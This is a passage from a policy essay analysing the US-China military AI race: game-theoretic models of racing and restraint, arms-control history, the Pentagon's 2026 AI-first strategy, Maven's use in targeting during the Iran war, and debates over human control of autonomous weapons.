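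Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the broader historical case. Prasad and Welch summarize him as arguing that great powers that want to dominate must harness general-purpose technologies, which improve work in almost every industry. One of his main examples is from the late nineteenth century, when Germany led the world in chemistry, the most glamorous science-based industry of the time. But the United States overtook the other powers in productivity because it spread machine tools and standardized parts through many ordinary industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. On this view, an army with a slightly worse model and 10,000 people who can use it well will beat one with the best model and a few hundred experts.

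The Pentagon's planners now accept much of this. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the January 2026 US military AI strategy as a bet that the side that learns and deploys fastest will win.

One objection to Ding is that AI spreads faster than steam engines or electric motors did. Arbel and Tokson mostly mean that ideas pass quickly from one country to another, as they did from OpenAI to DeepSeek. That supports Ding's argument, because if both sides soon have the same invention, only how they use it can give one an advantage. Rapid spread within an organization would count against him, since the side with the better model could then benefit before its rival caught up.

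Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to change their whole layout, whereas an analyst can start using a new language model the day it arrives. Battlefield AI is harder to adopt quickly. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that it needs clean data, secure places to run, clear authority and links to old systems that were not designed for it, and that most programmes get stuck on these requirements. Adoption is therefore likely to be fast for work that people already do at a computer, and slow for anything that involves weapons, training and other units.

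### Three different gaps

People arguing about who is ahead often mix up how good each country's models are, how much compute it has to run them, and what its armed forces do with them.

The gap in models is the easiest to measure. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a larger gap of six to seven months in hacking and other security work.

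Both figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also has models it has not released, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. American companies hold models back too, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The evidence on compute is weaker. For *Is America Winning The AI Race?*, Petr Svab (2026) asked ten defence and cybersecurity experts, most of whom thought the United States had more computing power and better chips. The article relies on their opinions instead of measurements, and it was written for a newspaper that is fiercely critical of the Chinese government. Still, few specialists would dispute that the United States leads in compute.

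Compute matters mainly because it determines how much work a country's AI can do. If two countries have equally good models and one has five times as many chips to run them on, it can search five times as many networks for flaws or examine five times as many satellite images. The extra chips help less when a drone's radio is jammed and it can't connect to them. According to The Cipher Brief, most military AI works only while it is connected, and the Pentagon cannot build OpenAI's models into weapons because it can reach them only through the cloud.

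Neither country leads in every military use of AI. American forces have far more experience of using it in combat. They struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war against Iran, with AI-enabled systems in wide use, according to New Kerala's *Pentagon Overhaul*. Yet Pentagon officials thought China was ahead in wingman drones. Bresnick warned in 2024 that it was hard to tell how advanced either military was, and much of the work is still secret.

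The gaps in models and in use can be combined in a simple sum:

$$\text{age of the AI in service} = \text{delay behind the frontier} + \text{time to adopt it}$$

Scharre's point is that a country with worse laboratories can still have more advanced AI in its weapons if its military adopts new models faster. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind American ones, and the US military takes five years to put a new model into a weapon while the PLA takes four. American troops would then have AI five years behind the best American models, and Chinese troops would have AI four and a half years behind them.

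The result is different for hacking. The National Security Agency had Mythos while Anthropic was still withholding it from the public. If both countries can put a new model to work in a month, the American hackers' model is one month old and the Chinese hackers' is seven months old, so nearly all of the difference comes from the laboratories. Scharre himself expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest.

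A six-month lead could also have effects that last much longer. A country that is briefly better at finding flaws could use that time to get into its rival's networks. Intruders can stay for years, as Volt Typhoon did, so they might still be there after the rival's models have caught up.

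## Whether the race is inevitable

A race without a finish could still be one that both countries slow down or leave. Many Americans think this is impossible, and their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives a large advantage to whichever military is ahead in it.
2. Neither country can trust the other to hold back.
3. Neither can check whether the other is holding back.
4. So each must race, even if both would prefer not to.

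Michèle Flournoy (2023), a former head of policy at the Pentagon, makes a version of this argument in *AI Is Already at War*, an essay that Senator Chuck Schumer's office republished. She calls stopping American AI progress "impossible", because the mathematics is everywhere, the skills have spread, and creativity and profit both drive the research. She thinks stopping it would also be a mistake, because China might then be able to fight at a speed the United States could not match. She wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, and discloses that she has advised two companies that supply the US military with AI.

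Flournoy is probably right that nobody can stop AI research altogether, but this doesn't make a military race inevitable. Nobody can stop research in chemistry either, yet almost every government has renounced chemical weapons. Flournoy herself wants strict testing of any AI involved in the use of force, which is a form of restraint. The useful question is which kinds of restraint two rivals can keep up when neither trusts the other.

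### The security dilemma

Gan (2026), following the political scientist Robert Jervis, explains in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the security dilemma can lead two countries to arm against each other even if neither plans to attack, and can leave both worse off. Suppose the United States buys thousands of drones to help defend Taiwan. Chinese planners see that the drones could also hit Chinese ports, so they buy more of their own. American planners then take the Chinese drones as proof that they were right to worry.

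Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI is hard to classify as either, since a model like Mythos helps both the people who repair software and the people who break into it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Each side may therefore overestimate what the other has.

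Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program caused alarm when it reached superhuman strength at Go. Chinese military researchers then repeatedly linked the company's abilities to those of the United States more broadly, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). The American government had not built AlphaGo, but it could not easily have proved that it would never benefit from the technology.

The security dilemma explains only part of the rivalry. If Xi wants the option of taking Taiwan by force and the United States wants to deny it to him, their goals conflict, and better information would not change that. In Richardson's terms, reassurance can lower $k$, each side's reaction to the other's weapons, but it does little to reduce $g$, the reasons to arm that would exist even without those weapons.

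### Two games

Game theory makes the inevitability argument easier to test. Suppose each country either races or restrains itself without knowing what the other will do. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

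The race can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If China restrains itself, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. The same is true for China, so both countries race and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the dilemma to American AI companies too, since a company that slows down alone may lose business to the others.

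The result depends on racing alone being the best outcome for a country. Suppose instead that racing alone risks an accident that hurts both countries, so that it is worth 3 to the country that races, while joint restraint is worth 4.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing no longer always pays. If the United States thinks China will restrain itself with probability $p$, restraint is worth $4p$ on average and racing is worth $3p + (1-p)$. Restraint is better when

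$$4p > 3p + (1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Restraint by both countries is now a stable outcome, because neither would gain by racing alone. But a race between them is also stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each expects the other to do.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the contest to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this second kind. If superintelligence would be decisive, as supporters of racing believe, a race to build it could start a great-power war or end with nobody in control of the result.

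Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each game applies. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. When states think it would be fairly mild, both race. When they think it would be worse, they can be in the trust game, and when they think it would be terrible, both pause without needing to trust each other. In some cases the leader pauses but the country behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, because a small shortcut can then decide who wins. The US and China are close to that position, since their best public models are only months apart.

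*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues against this optimism. If leaders think that coming second would be infinitely bad, they will race however large the shared catastrophe might be. The logic is sound, but the assumption is extreme. A country that came second in AI would still have nuclear weapons unless the winner could neutralize them. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts the winner could, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find submarines and mobile missiles. But some leaders may still fear total defeat, and they would act on that fear.

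All of these models concern superintelligence, while most military AI is more ordinary. Software that sorts satellite images faster gives its owner an advantage and is unlikely to cause a shared disaster, so the first game probably fits it. Letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is closer to the second game. A country gains little from this if its rival does not do it, and a mistake could kill people in both countries. The question of whether "the AI race" is inevitable therefore groups together many different contests.

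### Repeating the game

Restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the two countries play it repeatedly, because a country that cheats can expect its rival to respond later.

Suppose the two countries play the first game repeatedly, with no known end. Let $d$ be the weight a country gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that $d = 0.9$ means a payoff in the next round counts for 90% of the same payoff now. Suppose also that both countries restrain themselves until one notices that the other has cheated, and then both race for ever. A violation goes unnoticed for $L$ rounds.

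Permanent restraint pays 3 in every round, which adds up to $3/(1-d)$. A cheat gets 4 for $L$ rounds and 1 in every round after that. Restraint is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-d} \ge \frac{4(1-d^L) + d^L}{1-d}$$

which simplifies to

$$d^L \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$$

At $d = 0.9$, $L$ can be at most 10, because $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.35 and $0.9^{11}$ is about 0.31. If a round is a month, restraint holds as long as each country notices cheating within ten months. At $d = 0.8$ the limit is four rounds, and at $d = 0.95$ it is 21.

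This changes the third premise of the inevitability argument. Each country has to detect the other's cheating early enough to make it not worthwhile, but its checks don't have to be perfect or immediate. How early depends on how much leaders care about the future.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a more realistic model. Two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, and developing it beyond what is safe exposes both to disaster. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. Whatever the delay, the firms race if the danger is low and can hold back if it is high enough. At levels of danger in between, they can hold back only if the delay is short enough, because a long delay gives a firm that cheats time to build a lead its rival can't undo. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply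 to the United States and China.

Gan quantifies the delay for a pause in AI development, using a hypothetical scenario with a leader and a follower. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up, and a 32% chance of detection within that time would be enough to deter it. That is a weak guarantee, because a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The guarantee also weakens over time because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After two years, a follower that cheated could catch up in less than six months, so inspectors who were fast enough at first would be too slow.

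Permanent racing is also a crude punishment. If monitoring wrongly reported a violation in 2% of rounds, two honest countries would start racing after 50 rounds on average. A real agreement would need milder responses to small violations and a way to investigate suspicions. Even when restraint is possible, joint racing remains stable in all of these models, so faster detection allows two countries to stop racing but doesn't ensure that they will.

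### Why a decisive prize is harder to resist

The repeated game can sustain restraint only if neither country knows which round is the last. If both knew that round 20 was the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in it, because the other could not punish them afterwards. They would then have no reason to hold back in round 19 either, and so on back to the first round. An infinite race has no last round, so the threat of future racing always remains.

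A decisive prize also makes cheating more attractive. If unnoticed cheating pays $T$ per round instead of 4, the condition becomes

$$d^L \ge \frac{T-3}{T-1}$$

With $T = 10$ and $d = 0.9$, each country has to notice a violation within two rounds instead of ten, and with $T = 20$, within one. If a cheating country could disarm its rival before the rival noticed, no later punishment would matter.

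*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds the same effect among companies. In its illustrative model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts. With a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. Removing the prize for finishing first eliminates more than 90% of the extra risk of catastrophe that racing causes. That share depends on which other causes the calculation removes first. It averages 65%, but the prize is still the largest cause.

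So people who call the race infinite have, perhaps without meaning to, a better case for restraint than people who expect a winner. The atomic bomb shows why both views can seem plausible. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, notes that it would have mattered enormously if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first during the Second World War. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. The advantage of being first was much smaller once several countries could retaliate.

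### A model of racing and safety

Racing can also make countries careless. The best-known model of this comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, $c$, between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

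A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team succeeds, where $e$ is the level of enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are $n$ teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the team already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

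$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and $\mu = 1$, each team chooses $s = 0.5$, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with $\mu = 1$:

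| Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and it is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to take risks.

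This seems to contradict the repeated game, where information makes restraint possible. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses only once and the first to finish ends the contest, so no team can see a rival cutting corners and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) lets firms respond to each other, and slow detection can then make endless racing self-sustaining. An inspection that counted chips would show a country how capable its rival is, which may make the country reckless, but also what the rival is doing, which can let both hold back.

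The model's other assumptions also make it less applicable to weapons. It has one winner and one finish, which suits superintelligence better than drones. It rules out agreements between the teams. It also assumes that more safety always means less speed, which is often untrue in an army. A drone swarm that attacks its own side is useless as well as unsafe, so a military has selfish reasons to test it properly. Safety and speed conflict more over rare failures, such as software that mistakes an exercise for an attack, because hurried testing may miss them.

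### What earlier rivals managed

History offers several tests of the premises, and it is kinder to restraint than the inevitability argument suggests.

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 workers and nearby residents. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

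The Soviet Union cheated for nearly two decades, as the third premise would predict. The United States suspected this but did not restart its own programme. The first premise, a large military advantage, was missing, since American officials thought that biological weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack.

The ban on blinding lasers is closer to the case of military AI because it involved China. In 1995 governments agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company was already marketing one, and the US Army had been developing its own. China and the United States both later joined the ban. But they gave up little, since it still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage sensors, and armies have many other ways to disable a soldier.

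Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of whether rivals can limit an arms race, because nobody doubted the weapons' importance and the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other. The two countries still agreed to limits in 1972, by which time satellites had made large missile silos easy to count. Later treaties let each side inspect the other's bases. Gan notes that an American assessment of START, a treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and responding in time. This is the detection-delay problem in practice. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 today.

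That success came late and was incomplete. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, so both countries added warheads. China never joined the treaties, and the last one limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Rivals can restrain a race for decades without ending it, and they may shift the competition to whatever their agreements don't cover.

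The supposed missile gap shows how a country can race against a rival that is hardly competing. In the late 1950s American intelligence warned that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States was in fact ahead. It still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, because by then it had other reasons to build them and a programme under way.

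Distrust alone does not make a race inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and still limited some weapons. Restraint was easiest when a weapon offered little advantage or when each side could see what the other had built. Military uses of AI differ in both respects. Inspectors might be able to count the chips in a large data centre, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a drone waits for a person's approval before it attacks, because a software update could change that overnight. Judging by these cases, the argument that a race is inevitable is strongest for useful software that is easy to hide, and weakest for reckless uses that neither military much wants.

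### Who gains from the story of a race

Some critics think that companies have talked Washington into the race, and Transformer gives several examples. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition could make America fall behind China. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

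The charge is convincing where the claims about China were weak. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that Chinese leaders take a very practical view of AI, and China has not gathered its computing power into one state project. Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

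But the story of a race could be true even if companies profit from it. Transformer accepts that some people who tell it have legitimate concerns. Transformer's own main funder concentrates on catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies, with Nvidia wanting to sell chips abroad and Anthropic wanting tighter controls. In July 2026, according to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development. This suggests that the race is not only a sales pitch.

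The critics' evidence is also mostly about superintelligence and the civilian economy, and economic plans would not normally describe the PLA's targeting software. The case for a military rivalry rests largely on the PLA's own publications, requests to companies and public displays, not on claims by American companies. There is also some Chinese interest in superintelligence, though the example Roussel and colleagues give is a company's plan and not a national programme. They note that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

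The military rivalry is real, but there is little evidence of a Chinese national race to superintelligence. Confusing the two could make such a race more likely. In the trust game above, an American official who thinks China is 60% likely to restrain itself does better by holding back, with an average payoff of 2.4, than by racing, with 2.2. If talk of a race lowers the official's estimate to 40%, racing becomes the better choice, by 1.8 to 1.6, though nothing in China has changed. Chinese officials can make the same calculation. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said the plan had made life much harder for people in China arguing for safeguards.

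## The proposal to field military AI faster

Many American officials conclude from the rivalry with China that the United States should give its soldiers AI sooner. This proposal applies Scharre's and Ding's point that adoption matters more than invention.

The argument also rests on learning. Soldiers who use a tool discover its faults, engineers fix them, and the next version works better. Suppose each round makes a tool 5% better. After two years, an army that completes a round every month has a tool 3.2 times as good as the original, while an army that takes three months per round has one only 1.5 times as good. The usual example is the war in Ukraine, where both armies keep altering their drones and jammers to outdo each other. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties there, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

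An army may learn more from a slower round of changes, though. If three months of careful trials made the tool 16% better, the slower army would keep up with the faster one. Speed therefore helps most where soldiers can tell quickly whether a change worked. A Ukrainian drone pilot knows the same afternoon, but an American officer preparing for a war over Taiwan may not know until the war starts.

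### The January 2026 strategy

The current American plan is a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's secondary name for the Defense Department. Hegseth signed it on 9 January. He orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and starts with seven projects:

- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with and against AI.
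- Agent Network develops AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, for everything from planning a campaign to executing a kill chain.
- Ender's Foundry builds better simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant concerns deterrence, and promises to replace "static postures" with "dynamic pressure". The memorandum does not explain what that means in practice.
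- GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million staff, at all levels of secrecy.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Each project has one leader, who reports monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration. Every service and command had 30 days to name at least three more projects to follow. The most demanding deadline is for the newest AI models, which Hegseth wants in use within 30 days of their public release. He makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

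The obstacles, which he calls "blockers", include rules on data sharing, security approval, testing, contracts and hiring. Staff must weigh the risks of removing them "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Exercises that make no serious use of AI face a budget review.

In the same document, Hegseth also judges moving too slowly to be riskier than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't estimate either risk. He expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", so he would be accepting the risk of imperfect alignment again with every generation of weapons.

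### From prototype to trusted use

A working prototype still has several steps to go before a unit can depend on it.

| Step | Why it takes time | Hegseth's change |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Different offices own the data, and some won't share it | An office that refuses a request from the department's AI office must justify itself within seven days |
| Security approval | An official must accept the risk of running the software on each network | Networks should accept one another's approvals |
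| Testing | Testers need realistic conditions and an enemy who tries to fool the system | Officials should remove testing rules that slow fielding |
| Training | Users must learn when the tool is wrong | Each service and command appoints a lead for AI |
| Funding | Planners start on a budget about two years before the money arrives | Projects draw on a reserve and on money Congress passed in 2025 |

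Suppose, with invented numbers, that these steps take two, six, four, three and 15 months, one after another. Cutting security approval from six months to one would shorten the total from 30 months to 25, but funding would still take 15 of those months, and Congress holds much of the power over funding.

The 30-day rule for new models can conflict with proper testing. If a supplier releases a model every two months and a proper test takes three, a unit can't have a model that is both the latest and properly tested. This hardly matters for drafting emails but matters a great deal for choosing targets, and Hegseth sets the same deadline for both.

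His planned measure of success also has a weakness. Future funding will depend mainly on how much staff use each system and on its effect on their missions. Usage is easier to measure than effect, so a tool that people open every day because their commander checks the figures could outscore one that greatly helps a few analysts.

### Replicator and the shortage of drones

The Pentagon had already tried to field autonomous systems faster. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger forces. The Pentagon had hundreds of them by the August 2025 deadline.

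Some of the systems the Pentagon had chosen were unreliable, and others were expensive or slow to make. It also struggled to find software that could direct drones from many makers. That summer, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled in a Navy test off California and another had rammed it.

Fielding hundreds of new systems in two years is still fast for the Pentagon, where a major weapon often takes more than ten years. But Replicator had the personal backing of the department's second-highest official, so obstructive paperwork is a poor explanation for its shortfall. Manufacturing limits and immature software held it back, and a board that waives regulations can't do much about either.

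Congress has also tried to speed up purchases. *Bipartisan House proposal aims to speed up defense acquisition work* (Shane, 2025) described a plan that could become a template for changing how the military plans and buys weapons. The 2026 defence act, which became law in December 2025, put related programmes under single managers and strengthened the preference for commercial products. It also set limits on speed. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for programme managers, compares Hegseth's demand for wartime speed with the act's binding provisions, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive because they are law.

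The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the military still buys new technology too slowly and has only partly absorbed the lessons of recent wars. It also partly blames Congress. In the 2025 budget year, the armed forces spent a whole year under a stopgap funding law for the first time, and the Pentagon generally can't start new programmes under such a law.

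### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". The Army, Navy and other US services buy equipment and train people, and separate commands use them to fight. The new command would do some of both. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it would move decisions and money closer to frontline units and put their operators in direct contact with entrepreneurs. The services will also create career paths for specialists in autonomous weapons.

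This addresses a real cause of slow learning, because the people who discover a drone's faults are rarely the people who can order a better one. But the command does not exist yet. Hegseth wants to establish it by 1 October 2027, and a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that a memo of 3 December sets early January for choosing a nominee to lead it. The Pentagon also needs new legislation, and support for the command in the annual defence bill looks weak.

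The funding is also in doubt. The administration requested $53.6 billion for its drone programme in a separate budget bill that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that this bill would probably not pass, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The Senate's ordinary spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Democrats, who take over both chambers in January, have promised to scrutinise Pentagon contracts closely, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

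### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is the best American example of a military AI tool in routine use. It grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017 to recognize objects in drone video. The company Palantir now operates it, and it has become the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence.

TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* describes how analysts looked through satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then passed the data to Claude and other language models. The models helped to identify possible targets and write one-page reports for the analysts' superiors. American forces used Claude in this way in operations against Iran, according to the BBC report *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, carried by MyJoyOnline.

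American forces hit 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. People could still have checked the targets at that rate. If an officer needs 20 minutes to review a target, 14 officers on duty at all times could review 1,000 in a day, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. The number of strikes shows that Maven can keep up with a large campaign, but not how many of the targets were correct, which a commander would need to know before trusting it further.

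Maven took nine years to get this far. It improved through constant use by real units, which in one respect supports the argument for fielding military AI faster. But its history also suggests that building users' trust in a system takes longer than building the software.

### The case against haste

Hicks also wanted faster adoption, but she said in remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio in 2023 that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems". Testing can find a system's faults before an enemy does. Yet Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by about half in May 2025, even though the department is trying to field more systems.

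Even a well-tested system can fail if its users trust it too much. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Patriot had been in service for almost 20 years. An official review found that crews ran it in a largely automatic mode and had learned to trust its software, which sometimes mistook friendly aircraft for missiles.

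More accurate software can let more errors through if its users check it less carefully. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong, but its users are suspicious and catch 80% of the errors, so 20 wrong targets get through. If an improved version is wrong only 5% of the time, but its users relax and catch only 40% of the errors, 30 wrong targets get through.

Training can reduce the danger, but a little experience may not be enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an algorithm. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew slightly more trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Most participants were not soldiers and no lives were at stake, so the result may not carry over to a headquarters. If it does carry over, giving AI to three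 million people at once will put many of them at the level of knowledge where excessive trust is most likely.

Relying on AI can also erode skills. The best evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 Polish study, after doctors had become used to AI help in colonoscopies, their rate of detecting growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. An officer who has always planned strikes with software would face a harder version of the problem, because an enemy would cut the connection at the worst moment.

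### The cost of delay

Advocates of speed reply that caution also causes deaths, though nobody investigates the deaths that an unused tool would have prevented. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently asked for more than 1,100 vehicles with hulls that deflect blasts from roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make these vehicles its top priority until 2007, even though roadside bombs were killing more American troops than any other weapon. People also make deadly mistakes without autonomous weapons. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread accurate data from their own ship and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

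Whether to wait depends partly on whether there is a war. Suppose a tool would save ten soldiers a month in combat, and three more months of testing has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would kill 200 people. In wartime, waiting loses 30 lives and saves 20 on average, so the army should field the tool now. In peacetime, waiting does little harm unless a war breaks out in those three months, so the army should test. Under Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if at war, the army would field the tool in both cases. He could fairly answer that the United States was at war with Iran seven weeks after he gave that instruction.

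The vehicles in Iraq are weaker support for cutting tests, because other armies had used similar designs for decades and the delay came from money and priorities. Most delays in fielding AI that are unrelated to safety are similar, such as when an office hoards data or a second security review repeats the first. The Pentagon could remove those delays and keep its testers, and this version of the proposal has the best evidence behind it.

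### The rule on autonomous weapons and Senator Kelly's bills

Pentagon policy allows a weapon that passes review to select and attack targets without a person approving every shot. The policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency.

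The directive is also policy, not law, so a defence secretary can rewrite it. Hegseth's strategy already requires officials to align all existing AI policy with its aims.

In June 2026 Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and former Navy pilot, introduced two bills, which his office describes in *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. The Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act would turn the directive's main principles into law. Commanders and operators would have to be able to understand, supervise and stop a system's use of force. The Pentagon would also keep a central database of failures and near misses, like the one for aviation safety. The database should appeal to anyone who wants the military to learn fast, because units can't learn from accidents that other units hide.

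The second bill, the WARP Act, has a Republican co-sponsor, Tom Cotton. It would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects soldiers' skills, identify jobs in which soldiers must keep those skills, and train people to fight when AI fails, but it would not slow the adoption of AI.

The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a version of Kelly's first measure for the 2027 defence bill, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The draft would forbid lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and ban the use of AI to monitor or target individuals in the United States, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports. The wording on lethal force comes from the directive, so it would permit about as much as the Pentagon permits now, but no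 defence secretary could drop it without Congress. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The committee's two bans resemble limits that Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to accept months earlier. The company had worked on classified networks since 2024, and in July 2025 it was one of four AI companies to sign defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. Hegseth's strategy then required that, within 180 days, every AI contract permit "any lawful use".

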